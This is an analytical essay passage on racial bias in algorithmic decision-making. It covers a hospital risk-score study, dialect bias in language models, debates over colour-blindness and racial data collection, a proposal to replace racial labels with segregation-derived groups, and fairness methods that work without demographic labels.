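American health systems use commercial software to choose patients for care-management programmes, which offer extra attention from nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) examined one of them at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. The software used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year to produce a risk score. The hospital automatically put forward patients in the top 3 percent and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. The developer had deliberately left race out of the inputs.

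At the cut-off for the top 3 percent of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Black patients therefore had to have about a quarter more chronic illnesses, on average, to get the same score.

The fault came from the developer's choice to predict next year's medical costs, when the programme was for people with the greatest medical needs. Sick people usually cost more, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to appointments, discrimination by doctors and distrust of doctors. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so anyone who checked it against costs would have called it unbiased.

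They then trained three new versions on the hospital's data, all without race, and looked at the patients each version placed in the top 3 percent.

| What the software predicts | Black share of the top group | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
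| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The developer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients nationwide and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. A version that predicted a mixture of health and cost cut the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

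Further improvement may be possible. Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. But the simulation used records of how sick each patient turned out to be, which real software would not have.

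Doctors' choices raised the share of Black patients only slightly. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. The figure would have been 18.3 percent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9 percent if it had picked those with the most predicted illnesses at each score.

This is strong evidence that a system without racial labels can reproduce racial inequality on a large scale. But step 2 is too sweeping, because a better prediction target removed most of the bias, and the repaired software still did not use race.

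Finding the fault, however, did require race labels. The Society of Actuaries had already evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, including this one, by how well they predicted costs. Someone could have worked out without racial data that cost is a poor measure of need, but researchers saw the size of the racial gap only when they compared Black and white patients. So step 1 fails to distinguish between two uses of race. Designers can feed it into a decision, or auditors can use it to check decisions that a program made without it.

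### Dialect as a sign of race

Unlike a hospital's dataset, a language model has no race column to delete, and the way people write can suggest their race. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested how models respond to African American English, a dialect that developed among the descendants of enslaved people in the United States.

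They adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners hear the same message in two dialects and judge the speakers. Their material included 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. For example, "I be so happy" becomes "I am so happy". They gave the tweets to twelve versions of five models, the newest of which was GPT-4, and, without mentioning race in the prompts, asked what the writer was like.

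The models linked African American English with traits such as "lazy" and "stupid", and with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary criminal trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, they convicted 68.7 percent of defendants who used African American English and 62.1 percent of those who used standard English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed murder, they sentenced 27.7 percent of the first group and 22.8 percent of the second to death. Texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors did not produce the same pattern, so a general bias against non-standard writing does not explain it.

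Developers had already tried to remove racial bias from some of these models through human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3.5, which had this training, with GPT-3, which did not. They scored the traits each model chose on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| What the prompt reveals | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
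|---|---|---|
| The person's race, in words | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Only the person's dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Training on human feedback made the model describe Black people much more favorably when a prompt named them. Its response to their dialect stayed about the same, and the small difference could easily be chance.

These conviction rates do not predict real verdicts, because no court decides a case on a single tweet. But newer models still show the pattern. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) tested ten models with public weights. It put 260 statements, each in several varieties of English, into prompts about choosing a tenant, a neighbour or a roommate, and measured how likely each model was to continue with words such as "reliable" or "risky". All ten linked African American English with more negative words than they did standard American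 English.

They also included two kinds of English from Nigeria. Nigerian Pidgin, which many people look down on as "broken English", did worst. Nigerian Standard English, the variety used in schools and offices, did better than standard American English when the prompt was about a tenant, but worse as the relationship became more personal. The models therefore seem to respond to a dialect's prestige as well as to the race it suggests. This part of the result is less secure because a language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, although two native speakers checked them.

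The format of the question matters too. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate tweets on twelve traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The gap between dialects grew when a model was given both versions of a tweet together, as it might be when ranking job candidates, although some other versions of one model, Llama, did not show this increase. Naming the dialect widened the gap further. This differs from the result for GPT-3.5, but naming a dialect is not the same as naming a race, and human feedback may cover race better than dialect.

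Kondapally and colleagues also trained a model to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This narrowed the gap for some traits when the model rated one tweet at a time, but not consistently when the model compared two. Neither study covers the leading commercial models of late 2026.

The training data may be part of the cause. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that African American English makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 percent of the documents in major datasets, partly because quality filters remove it. The programs that score a model's answers during training also tend to rate white mainstream English higher.

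These findings are compatible with the résumé tests in which Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that language models preferred Black candidates. A model could favour an applicant because of a Black-sounding name and still mark down the same applicant's writing. An audit that changes only the name would miss the second effect. Step 2 is well supported for language models, because hiding race from the prompt leaves many other signs of it.

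### Colour-blind reasoning and its critics

Watson-Daniels (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism*, argues that fairness researchers often think about race in ways that hide the problem they want to solve. The argument borrows from Eduardo Bonilla-Silva, who described four ways in which Americans explain racial inequality without seeming prejudiced. A lender whose rule refuses more Black applicants might use any of them:

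| Type of explanation | What the lender might say |
|---|---|
| Abstract liberalism | "We apply the same rule to everybody." |
| Naturalisation | "People like to live near others like themselves, so districts differ." |
| Cultural racism | "Some communities don't teach their children to save." |
| Minimisation | "Discrimination is too rare now to make much difference." |

Watson-Daniels sees the same habits in research when authors omit the racial history of a problem or treat past discrimination as irrelevant to the present. Part of the remedy is to pay more attention to the experience of people from racial minorities, without assuming that every minority researcher is an expert on racism.

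This is a useful warning, because the hospital software applied a neutral rule to everyone and the rule was still unfair. But labelling an explanation "naturalisation" does not show that it is false. Preferences about neighbours can contribute to segregation, as in Schelling's model, and researchers need evidence to determine whether they do so in a given city.

Supporters of colour-blindness would also deny that their view avoids the subject. Justice John Marshall Harlan, the only dissenter in *Plessy v. Ferguson*, recognised the racial ranking and wanted the law to take no part in it. He wrote that the Constitution "is color-blind, and neither knows nor tolerates classes among citizens". In the same opinion, he described white Americans as dominant in education, wealth and power, and expected them to remain so.

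Modern supporters of ignoring race make a moral argument, that people deserve to be treated as individuals, and a practical one, that other facts identify those who need help more accurately. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) says that when the Supreme Court rejected race-conscious college admissions in 2023, it identified the moral harm as an injury to the dignity of people whom an institution reduces to their race. In *The End of Race Politics* (2024), the writer Coleman Hughes argues for ignoring race in public policy and private life, and for directing help by economic disadvantage instead.

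A supporter of colour-blindness can reasonably claim the repaired hospital software as a success, because it treats equally sick patients more alike without using their race. Whether auditors may ask about race is a harder question for this view, and some supporters think they may not. In 2003 Californians voted on Proposition 54, which would have stopped state and local government from classifying people by race for most purposes. Its backers argued that official categories keep people thinking in racial terms, which is close to step 3 of the dilemma. About 64 percent of voters rejected it, after opponents warned that it would hide inequalities in health and education.

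### Measuring whether labels reify race

Benthall and Haynes argue for step 3 from history and theory, without measuring the effect. If labels reify race, or make it seem more natural, researchers could look for several forms of this effect after an institution starts to record race.

| Possible effect of recording race | What a researcher could measure |
|---|---|
| People think of race as more natural | Agreement that races differ deeply in their genes |
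| People use racial categories more readily | How quickly and consistently they sort strangers by race |
| People treat racial groups more differently | Gaps in callbacks, loans or friendships |
| Other institutions copy the categories | How many forms, rules and programs depend on them |

The last effect has certainly happened, for example when companies and schools copied the federal categories. But a category can spread without becoming more unequal, so the other three effects matter more for the ranking.

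Experiments show that official use of a category can affect how people think. From the 1990s, the psychologist Rebecca Bigler and colleagues gave schoolchildren blue or yellow T-shirts to wear for several weeks. Children came to favour their own group when teachers used the colours to organise the class, but not when teachers ignored the colours.

In *Learned Inequality* (2017), Brian Donovan randomly assigned school students to biology lessons that did or did not mention racial differences in bones and genetic disease. Over three months, those whose lessons mentioned race came to see the races as more genetically different and became less interested in mixing with people of other races.

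Statistics about inequality can also have unwelcome effects. Allison Skinner-Dorkenoo and colleagues reported in 2022 that white Americans who read about racial inequalities in COVID-19 became less afraid of the disease and less supportive of precautions against it. Similarly, voters in Hetey and Eberhardt's experiment were less willing to sign a petition after seeing more Black prisoners.

These results make step 3 more plausible. But in each case people saw the categories or the figures, whereas loan officers need not see the race data in a confidential audit. To test such an audit directly, a bank with 200 branches could ask applicants for their race at 100 of them, chosen at random, and hide the answers from the staff who decide on loans. If recording race reifies it, staff or customers at those branches should later score higher on the first three measures in the table than those at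 the other branches.

France offers a rougher test, because its census does not ask about race and its law tightly restricts collecting such data. Yet in a 2019 comparison of hiring experiments in nine countries by Lincoln Quillian and colleagues, France had one of the highest levels of discrimination against non-white applicants, well above the United States. This shows that employers can ascribe race to applicants and act on it without official labels. It does not show that leaving race out of records makes discrimination worse, because France differs from the United States in many other ways.

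### Other risks of demographic data

Collecting race data can harm people even if it never changes how anyone thinks. In 1942 the Census Bureau gave the US Army neighbourhood counts of Japanese Americans, which helped the Army remove them to camps. The counts came from the 1940 census, which Japanese Americans had answered for unrelated reasons.

*Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, by Andrus and Villeneuve, describes several ways similar problems can arise today. An organisation can put data to a new use. For example, the government had built a tool to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending and help plan their rehabilitation. In March 2020, when the pandemic began, the Bureau of Prisons started using it to help decide whom to send home. People may also withhold information once they distrust the collector. Far fewer users of the dating app Grindr shared their HIV status on it after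 learning that the company had passed this information to analytics firms.

Other risks affect whole groups. An analyst who compares outcomes by race, without data on how police or doctors treat people, may attribute the difference to something about the group. Andrus and Villeneuve describe this as studying race instead of racism. This part of their account comes closest to reification. Publishing each gap with evidence about its cause might help, although the white Americans in the COVID-19 experiment reacted badly even to an explanation of the causes.

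Whoever holds the data can also decide what counts as fair. Walsh, Rey and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms in the Stacks*, studied a commercial example involving books instead of people. Since 2021, large book distributors have sold American libraries automated reports on how diverse their collections are, then recommended books to fill the gaps, usually from the distributors' own stock. Many of the librarians surveyed or interviewed found the reports convenient, but the reports reduce complicated identities to standard categories and often miss what a local community needs.

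An audit can distract from a larger question. Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision-Making and Its Consequences* gives the example of risk scores for people awaiting trial. The debate has focused mostly on whether the scores are racially biased, and much less on whether a court should ever detain someone because of a statistical prediction.

The usual reply is that nobody can correct an inequality they have not measured. For example, during the pandemic the federal government asked for the race of everyone treated for COVID-19 symptoms, but state and local agencies often left it out. Andrus and Villeneuve recount that this hid how severely the disease was affecting Black, Indigenous and Latino communities until the data improved. They also describe a familiar cycle in which a company releases a system, users expose discrimination, and the company hurriedly redesigns it.

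"Cannot" is slightly too strong, because interviews and small studies can also reveal unequal treatment, and a reform such as free transport to appointments could shrink a racial gap that nobody had measured. But no one would know how much the gap had shrunk, or whether another reform would have worked better.

The reply also does not justify collecting everyone's race. One hospital's records were enough to reveal a fault in software used across the country. The danger of misuse grows with the number of people on file, while a sample of a few thousand is often enough to estimate a gap. Outside organisations can hold the data, and encryption can let them calculate group averages without revealing anyone's race to the company. Andrus and Villeneuve point out that this protects privacy but gives people no say in how the categories describe them. To give people a say, they suggest data trusts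 or cooperatives in which those who supply the data help decide how it is used.

### A checklist for software, inputs and outputs

Benthall and Haynes propose three questions, each with answers A, B and C, to find out which side of the dilemma a particular system faces. The answers use Omi and Winant's idea of a racial project, which may be racist, anti-racist or neither.

| Question | A | B | C |
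|---|---|---|---|
| How did the designers treat race in the software? | They ignored it | They built a racial project | They let users carry out racial projects |
| Do the input data include racial labels? | Not explicitly | Yes, which others assigned | Yes, which people chose for themselves |
| Do the outputs include race? | No | Yes, the system assigns it | Users read it into the results |

An A points towards the first horn of the dilemma, the risk of reproducing inequality, and a B points towards the second. With a C, much depends on the users. A system can have more than one letter for the same question.

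Their main example is a Facebook feature that let advertisers choose an audience by "ethnic affinity". The categories were African American, Hispanic and Asian American, with none for white people. Facebook did not ask users for their race. It assigned an affinity based on the pages and posts they engaged with, and said this was not the same as race. In 2016 ProPublica found that advertisers could use the feature to hide housing advertisements from these groups, although federal law forbids racial discrimination in housing. Facebook later withdrew the feature.

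Benthall and Haynes describe the feature as a racial project that was itself neither racist nor anti-racist, but that allowed advertisers to carry out their own racist projects. So the software gets both B and C. The inputs get A because the records of users' activity had no racial labels. The outputs get B. Facebook's defence makes little difference to these answers, because a landlord who wants to avoid Black tenants can use "African American affinity" to do so whatever the company calls it.

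Researchers found that advertisers could still discriminate through other targeting options after the labels were removed. Following a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department, Facebook's parent company, Meta, began estimating race again, this time for an anti-racist project. Its system uses surnames and places to estimate the racial make-up of the people who see a housing advertisement, then adjusts delivery to reduce disparities.

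Image generators are a more recent case. In a 2026 audit, Mucher and colleagues gave three of them, including Google's Imagen 4 Fast, 150 prompts that named an occupation, a place or a surname but never a race, and requested 100 pictures for each prompt. They then had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, assign a race to the person in each picture, and compared the results with census figures. Imagen 4 Fast overrepresented people who looked white more than the other two did.

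The checklist gives different answers for the generator and the audit:

| System | Software | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's ethnic affinity | B and C | A | B |
| Image generator with prompts that do not mention race | A | A | C |
| Audit of the image generator | B | A | B |
| Hospital software that predicts cost | A | A | A |
| Hospital software that predicts health and cost | A | A | A |

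The audit gets a B for its outputs because Gemini assigns racial labels, though no real person is labeled, since the people in the pictures do not exist. Comparing those labels with the census is a different problem, because the census records how people describe themselves, while Gemini labels them by appearance. Suppose 40 percent of a county's residents identify as Hispanic, and Gemini would label a quarter of them white. A generator that depicted the county perfectly would then appear to make only 30 percent of people Hispanic.

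The last two rows show a more serious gap in the checklist. Both versions of the hospital software get three As, although one has 84 percent less bias than the other. A fourth question, about what the system predicts and whether past discrimination has affected it, would distinguish them. It is also not obvious how to answer the checklist for an audit that reports averages by race without labelling anyone in its results. Benthall and Haynes offer the checklist as a rough guide, and it works best for showing where in a system racial categories appear.

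### Comparing the two horns

The evidence that ignoring race causes harm is better than the evidence that using it does. Researchers have measured the harm in working software, traced how it arises, and found it in systems whose designers tried to avoid racial bias. It is not inevitable, since designers can choose a better prediction target, but they are unlikely to know they need one if nobody checks the results by race.

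The harm from using race depends much more on how an institution uses the labels. A feature that shows racial categories to thousands of advertisers gives them a new way to act on race. A confidential audit of a sample does not, and any effect it has on how people think about race is probably small compared with a gap like the one in the hospital. An institution can therefore avoid most of the dilemma by keeping race out of its decisions and using it to check them.

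In the lending example with a north and a south district, the bank could meet demographic parity or equal opportunity only by using each applicant's group. If it could not find more informative facts about its applicants, such as their record of paying rent, it would have to either leave a known gap in place or decide partly by race. The second option is harder to justify here because applicants and staff would know that race affected the result, and the law may not allow it.

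## Replacing racial labels with groups found from segregation

A bank that wants race out of its decisions but cannot close a known gap without some kind of group label could keep the A column and change what goes into it, as Benthall and Haynes suggest. A computer would look for the lines along which a population is segregated, using facts about people's appearance, class and ancestry but no racial labels, and sort people into race-like groups along those lines. An ordinary fairness method would then use these groups as the protected attribute.

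The idea follows from their cycle, in which segregation turns ascribed race into unequal results. If institutions treated segregated groups alike, segregation would do less damage, and the racial categories might lose some of what sustains them. The idea is also meant to avoid the choice between ignoring race and using it.

### From neighbourhoods to groups

The version for neighbourhoods has six steps:

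1. Describe each person with a vector, here a list of yes-or-no facts about appearance, class and national origin.
2. Add up the vectors of everyone in each neighbourhood, and scale the totals so that large and small neighbourhoods are comparable.
3. Find the first principal component, the combination of traits that varies most between neighbourhoods.
4. Give each person a score on that combination.
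5. Choose a threshold, and put everyone above it in one group and everyone else in the other.
6. Use the group as A.

Principal component analysis, the technique in step 3, is a standard way to summarise data with many columns. It treats each neighbourhood as a point on a graph with one axis for each trait. The first principal component is the direction in which these points spread out the most, described by a set of weights, one for each trait. Traits that vary a lot between neighbourhoods, and rise and fall together, get large weights with the same sign. This is unsupervised learning, because there is no recorded outcome to predict.

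An invented city has four census tracts of equal size. The table shows the share of residents with each trait.

| Tract | Darker-skinned | Low-income | Foreign ancestry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The tracts differ most in skin colour, somewhat less in income and hardly at all in foreign ancestry. The first component is about (0.87, 0.50, −0.01) and accounts for 97 percent of the variation between tracts. Each resident's score is therefore

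0.87 × darker-skinned + 0.50 × low-income − 0.01 × foreign ancestry

where each trait is 1 if the person has it and 0 otherwise. Foreign ancestry makes almost no difference, so the next table leaves it out.

| Resident | Score | Group at threshold 0.66 | Group at threshold 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned, low income | 1.37 | 1 | 1 |
| Darker-skinned, higher income | 0.87 | 1 | 1 |
| Lighter-skinned, low income | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
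| Lighter-skinned, higher income | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 0.66, the city's average score, darker-skinned people are in group 1 whatever their income, so the groups in effect match skin colour. At 0.40, poor lighter-skinned people join them. At 1.00, only poor darker-skinned people would be in group 1, and a darker-skinned surgeon would be in the other group.

Benthall and Haynes do not specify a threshold, and the choice has consequences. Suppose a lender gets 100 applications from each kind of resident.

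| Applicants | Approved at first | Approved after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned, low income | 30 | 40 |
| Darker-skinned, higher income | 60 | 100 |
| Lighter-skinned, low income | 40 | 100 |
| Lighter-skinned, higher income | 80 | 80 |

Before any adjustment for parity, the gap in approval rates between the race-like groups is 15 points at a threshold of 0.66 and almost 37 points at 0.40. The last column shows one way to reach demographic parity at the lower threshold, by approving 80 percent of each group. But most of the new loans go to lighter-skinned people on low incomes, and the gap between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned applicants grows from 15 points to 20. The lender could report perfect parity on the new labels even though it had widened the gap they were supposed to help close.

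The result also depends on the scaling in step 2. The example divides each total by the number of residents, but Benthall and Haynes ask only for a "normalized vector", which could also mean rescaling each tract's three numbers so that the vector has a length of one. On the same four tracts, that rescaling gives weights of (0.76, −0.29, −0.58), so being poor would move someone away from the darker-skinned end.

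### From friendships to groups

People who live on the same street may never speak, so Benthall and Haynes also sketch a version for social networks. This version relies on homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties. The computer adds the vectors of each linked pair, such as two friends, and finds the first component of these sums. It then scores and divides individuals as before.

To measure how segregated the resulting groups are, they suggest the assortativity coefficient, r:

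r = (Σ eᵢᵢ − Σ aᵢbᵢ) / (1 − Σ aᵢbᵢ)

Here eᵢᵢ is the share of all links that join two members of group i, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the shares of links that start and end in group i. Friendships have no direction, so aᵢ and bᵢ are equal. The sum of aᵢbᵢ is the share of links that would fall within groups if people chose friends at random. So r is 0 when friendships don't depend on group and 1 when nobody has a friend in the other group.

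Suppose two groups have equal numbers of friendships and 80 percent of all friendships are within a group. Chance would produce 50 percent, so r = (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If one group accounted for 13 percent of the ends of friendships, chance would put 77 percent of friendships within groups, and the same 80 percent would give an r of only 0.12.

The coefficient is sound, but the step before it has a flaw. Principal component analysis looks for variance, a measure of how widely values spread, and common traits vary more than rare ones. If p is the share of people with a trait, the variance of its sum across linked pairs is

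2p(1 − p)(1 + r)

| Trait | p | r | Variance of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above-average height | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| African ancestry | 0.13 | 1 | 0.45 |

In this imaginary network, people with African ancestry are friends only with each other, and height has no effect on friendship. The first component would still pick out height. Since 13 percent is close to the Black share of the American population, this failure is a problem for a method designed to find racial segregation.

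A designer can first standardise the traits by dividing each one by its standard deviation, so that all have the same variance. The formula becomes 2(1 + r), and ancestry scores higher, by 4 to 2. Rescaling every trait to run from 0 to 1 would not help, because yes-or-no traits already have that range.

Standardising does not fully solve the problem either. Three unsegregated traits that always occur together in the same people would have a combined variance of 6 and would score higher than the fully segregated trait. Subtracting the variance that randomly paired people would show works better, because it leaves only the part due to who is linked to whom.

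The neighbourhood version is less vulnerable, since nearly the same share of people in every large tract have an unsegregated trait. But it also favours common traits. A trait that half the population has can outrank a fully segregated trait that 13 percent have, even when the common trait is only about half as segregated.

### Which group ranks lower?

Both versions produce a column of 0s and 1s that, like the racial labels it replaces, does not rank the groups. Which group gets the 1 is arbitrary, because the weights with their signs reversed (−0.87, −0.50, 0.01) describe the same component but swap the groups. If leaving out the ranking is a fault in fairness formulas, using race-like groups does not correct it.

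A designer could easily restore part of the ranking. The weights on darker skin and low income have the same sign, so the darker-skinned end is also the poorer one. The designer could always code the poorer group as 1 and then use a procedure whose result depends on which group is coded 1. Stigma is harder to recover because the vectors don't include what people think of their neighbours.

The status view raises a more serious problem for the proposal. If the race-like groups identify a subordinated race in Haslanger's sense, Benthall and Haynes' own reasoning implies that labelling people by group strengthens the ranking. If the groups identify other people, the fairness method will protect the wrong people.

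Their best reply is that the new labels would do less harm than the old ones. A nameless group that a computer recalculates every year gives the public little to build a stereotype on. It would also fit the place where an institution works, which national categories may not. In the Public Books essay they add that such groups could ease the political conflict over affirmative action, since no familiar racial group would be officially favored. All this is plausible, but a confidential audit can use the ordinary racial labels and still keep them out of public view.

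The weak claim, that American racial categories are unequal now but need not be, fits the proposal better. On that view, race-like groups are only a tool for finding segregated people, and should be judged by how well they do that.

### Would the groups match race?

Benthall and Haynes wrote in 2019 that they had not implemented or tested the design, and no full implementation seems to have appeared since. *A Schelling Extended Model in Networks* (2022) comes close in one respect, using unsupervised learning to identify segregated census tracts in Washington, D.C., from their median house income, their latitude and the white share of their Black and white residents. But it groups tracts instead of people, and one of its three inputs is race. Using race is understandable, because the census publishes racial counts for every tract but no data on skin colour.

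The main risk Benthall and Haynes identify is that the components may not match recognised racial categories. They propose collecting racial labels and other traits for the same population and measuring how well one predicts the other. Validating the label-free method would therefore first require racial labels, at least for a sample.

They also see a possible benefit in a mismatch, since it could reveal a form of discrimination that isn't officially recognised. For example, a component that included ancestry might have identified Arab Americans as a group in a city where they live apart, even while the federal government counted them as white. But then both a match and a mismatch would count in the method's favour. To avoid this, a researcher would need separate evidence that people in a new group are treated worse, for example from a hiring experiment.

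A group can also face discrimination without being segregated. In the four tracts, residents with foreign ancestry are spread almost evenly, so the component does not identify them as a group, even though local employers might reject all their applications. Black Americans would also become harder to identify this way if neighbourhoods became more integrated, while a wealth gap that began under slavery could last for generations.

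Mistakes would be common even in a segregated city. Many Americans who identify as Black, and whom others see as Black, have fairly light skin. At a threshold of 0.66, the method groups them with white residents and groups dark-skinned immigrants from southern India with Black residents. More detailed ancestry data would reduce such errors but would also bring the groups closer to the census categories that the method was supposed to avoid.

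### Replacing race or measuring it

Hanna and colleagues agree with Benthall and Haynes that fairness research has treated racial categories as given, but they do not want to replace those categories with race-like ones. They argue that race is socially constructed but still has power as a way people sort one another, so measuring something else sidesteps the problem.

The hiring experiment by Kline and colleagues supports this objection. The applicants were invented and had no skin colour, so employers were reacting to the race that the names suggested. A race-like group would capture this discrimination only to the extent that it overlapped with the people employers consider Black.

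Hanna and colleagues also point out that race works differently in different institutions. They credit the method with tying its measure to a particular inequality, spatial segregation, but doubt that the same groups would make sense in an analysis of courts, schools or jobs. A supporter could partly answer this by replacing tracts with schools or workplaces, but each institution would then have its own set of groups, and a person might be in group 1 at work and group 0 at home. Researchers could not then trace how a disadvantage in one place leads to a disadvantage in another.

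Their third objection is that people will read race-like measures as race anyway. Genetics researchers warn the public not to treat genetic ancestry as race, yet customers of ancestry-testing companies do. Loan officers who noticed that most of group 1 was Black would probably treat the group as a race too. The new labels would then lose their main advantage over racial labels, unless the institution hid the new labels from its staff.

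Hanna and colleagues then question whether to classify people at all. They cite J. Khadijah Abdurahman, who argues that people should contest how algorithms define protected classes but should also reject putting human beings in cages. Their objection applies most clearly to tools such as COMPAS, where better groups would make the scores fairer without changing what courts do with them. It is weaker for lending, because most people who study unfair lending want more people to get loans.

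### The data the method needs

Unlike a race question, which takes one box on a form, the alternative that Benthall and Haynes propose in the Public Books essay needs, they write, detailed and regularly updated data on each person's appearance, ancestry, language and social class, possibly including biometric data (measurements of the body). They suggest that facial-analysis software could extract data on appearance from driver's licence photographs and that data on ancestry could come from genealogical databases.

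They accept that many people will object to this and that others could misuse the data. They reply with the familiar argument that an institution cannot correct an inequality it does not see. That is a good reason to collect some data on groups, but it does not show that photographs and family trees are better than a race question, which also makes inequality visible. An intruder would learn much less from the answers to a race question.

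The data would still reveal race. Regulators can already estimate race from a surname and an address, and adding skin colour and ancestry would make the estimate much more accurate. Benthall and Haynes themselves warn that racial labels in a dataset are always open to racist use, and the same is true of data from which anyone can reconstruct the labels.

Removing individuals' names would help only a little, because Step 2 of the method produces totals by ancestry for every tract, the same kind of table the Army used against Japanese Americans in 1942.

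An institution could limit the danger by calculating the component from a volunteer sample. But it would still need each new applicant's appearance, ancestry and income to assign them to a group. Loan applicants may well prefer ticking a box for their race to providing a photograph and their grandparents' birthplaces.

### Fairness without group labels

Other researchers have tried to do without the labels for more practical reasons. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* lists privacy rules, data-protection law and people's reluctance to disclose as common reasons developers lack them.

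Liu, Do and colleagues (2023), in *Group fairness without demographics using social networks*, start from homophily, as the network version does, but never assign anyone to a group. For each person, they average everybody's outcomes, giving the most weight to people who are close in the network. They then measure how unequal these averages are. If the network consists of two separate circles of equal size with average outcomes μ₁ and μ₂, the score is

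((μ₁ − μ₂)/(μ₁ + μ₂))²

For approval rates of 60 and 40 percent, this gives 0.04. Equal rates give 0.

They tested the idea on four networks for which they knew the real groups, which they hid from the method.

| Network | Hidden trait | r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| American political blogs | Political side | 0.81 | Inequality fell from 0.85 to 0.04 after changing 32% of decisions |
| Emails at a research institution | Department | 0.72 | Inequality fell from 2.45 to 0.09 after changing 29% of decisions |
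| Last.fm users in Asia | Country | 0.90 | Recommendations less fair for their cost than with known groups, but better than with no group information |
| Deezer users in Europe | Gender | 0.02 | No better than having no group information |

The two large falls are so large because Liu and colleagues started by giving all the good outcomes to selected groups. The Deezer result shows how the method performs when friendships carry no information about the trait. None of the network datasets included race. The method may work better for race than for gender, because sociologists find that race and ethnicity divide Americans' personal networks more strongly than age, religion, education, occupation or gender.

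Friendships also depend on hobbies, jobs and other things, which can distort the score. Liu and colleagues prove limits on this distortion for two equal groups. If the other influences on friendship are as strong as the hidden trait, a true inequality of 0.04 could appear as anything from 0.01 to 0.28. An auditor could therefore miss most of a racial gap or report it as several times its true size.

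Their experiments also compared their method with standard software that divides a network into separate communities. The software worked about as well on the Last.fm network, but it did badly at spreading information fairly on the political blogs because it mistook a few small, disconnected clusters for communities. Dividing a population into groups, as Benthall and Haynes propose, can create such errors, and averaging over similar people avoids them. The averages are still symmetric, though, and do not show which social circle has higher status.

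Another family of methods looks for people whom a program serves badly, regardless of their social ties. Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues proposed in 2018 to train a program for its worst-served people, whoever they are. If the program makes few mistakes for the worst-served tenth of the population, it cannot make many, on average, for any group of that size. But the worst-served tenth may be mostly people who are hard to predict for reasons unrelated to any social group. Preethi Lahoti and colleagues later narrowed the search to kinds of people that a computer can recognise from the recorded data.

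*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) learns groups from people's features and trains a separate predictor for each. A theorem limits how much worse this can be than training on the real groups, but the limit depends on how far the learned groups differ from the real ones, which a developer without racial labels cannot check.

These methods measure a program's mistakes against the recorded outcome, so they inherit any bias in that outcome. For example, a search for badly served patients would have missed the fault in the hospital software, because the fault was the choice to predict cost.

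Some auditors keep the racial categories but don't use individual labels. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) says that inferring people's protected characteristics often introduces bias and legal concerns. It instead combines separate datasets, such as a company's records and public statistics, and finds every joint distribution consistent with both. Suppose a bank approves 80 of 100 applicants in a district, and public figures imply that 40 of the 100 are Black and 60 are white. If all 20 refused applicants are Black, the approval rates are 50 percent for Black applicants and 100 percent for white ones. If all 20 are white, the rates are 100 and 67 percent. The true gap lies between these extremes.

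That range is too wide to support a conclusion, but more detailed statistics can narrow it, and the auditor never has to guess any applicant's race. This method seems more promising than race-like groups for an institution that wants to measure racial inequality without labelling people. It still relies on public statistics that the census has only because people answered a question about race.

### Rejecting racial categories on other grounds

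Doh, Höltgen and colleagues (2025), in *Position: The Categorization of Race in ML is a Flawed Premise*, also want machine learning to move away from racial categories, but their reasons have little to do with rank. They object that the usual categories come from the United States and fit other places badly, especially Europe, where racial categories are not commonly used. They also argue that fixed categories erase people of mixed race and encourage the belief that races have distinct natures.

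Khan and Fu made similar points about image datasets in 2021. Racial categories span whole continents, so they hide differences between ethnic groups, and they split some ethnic groups between categories. Khan and Fu thought adding categories would not be enough, because some people would always be multiracial or racially ambiguous.

The lay summary of *Position* recommends replacing categories with the traits that drive discrimination in each setting, such as skin tone, facial features, spoken language or nationality. Developers would choose these traits with experts and the affected communities. The list resembles Benthall and Haynes's vectors. The main differences are that people decide what matters instead of using a principal component to find it, and that the traits stay separate instead of being combined into a single group.

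Keeping the traits separate has advantages. The lender in the first example could not have used parity on a mixture of skin colour and income to hide a gap by skin colour. Developers of face-analysis software need to know how it performs on darker skin, whatever the person's race. In France, an auditor using American racial categories might count applicants with North African names as white and overlook how employers treat them.

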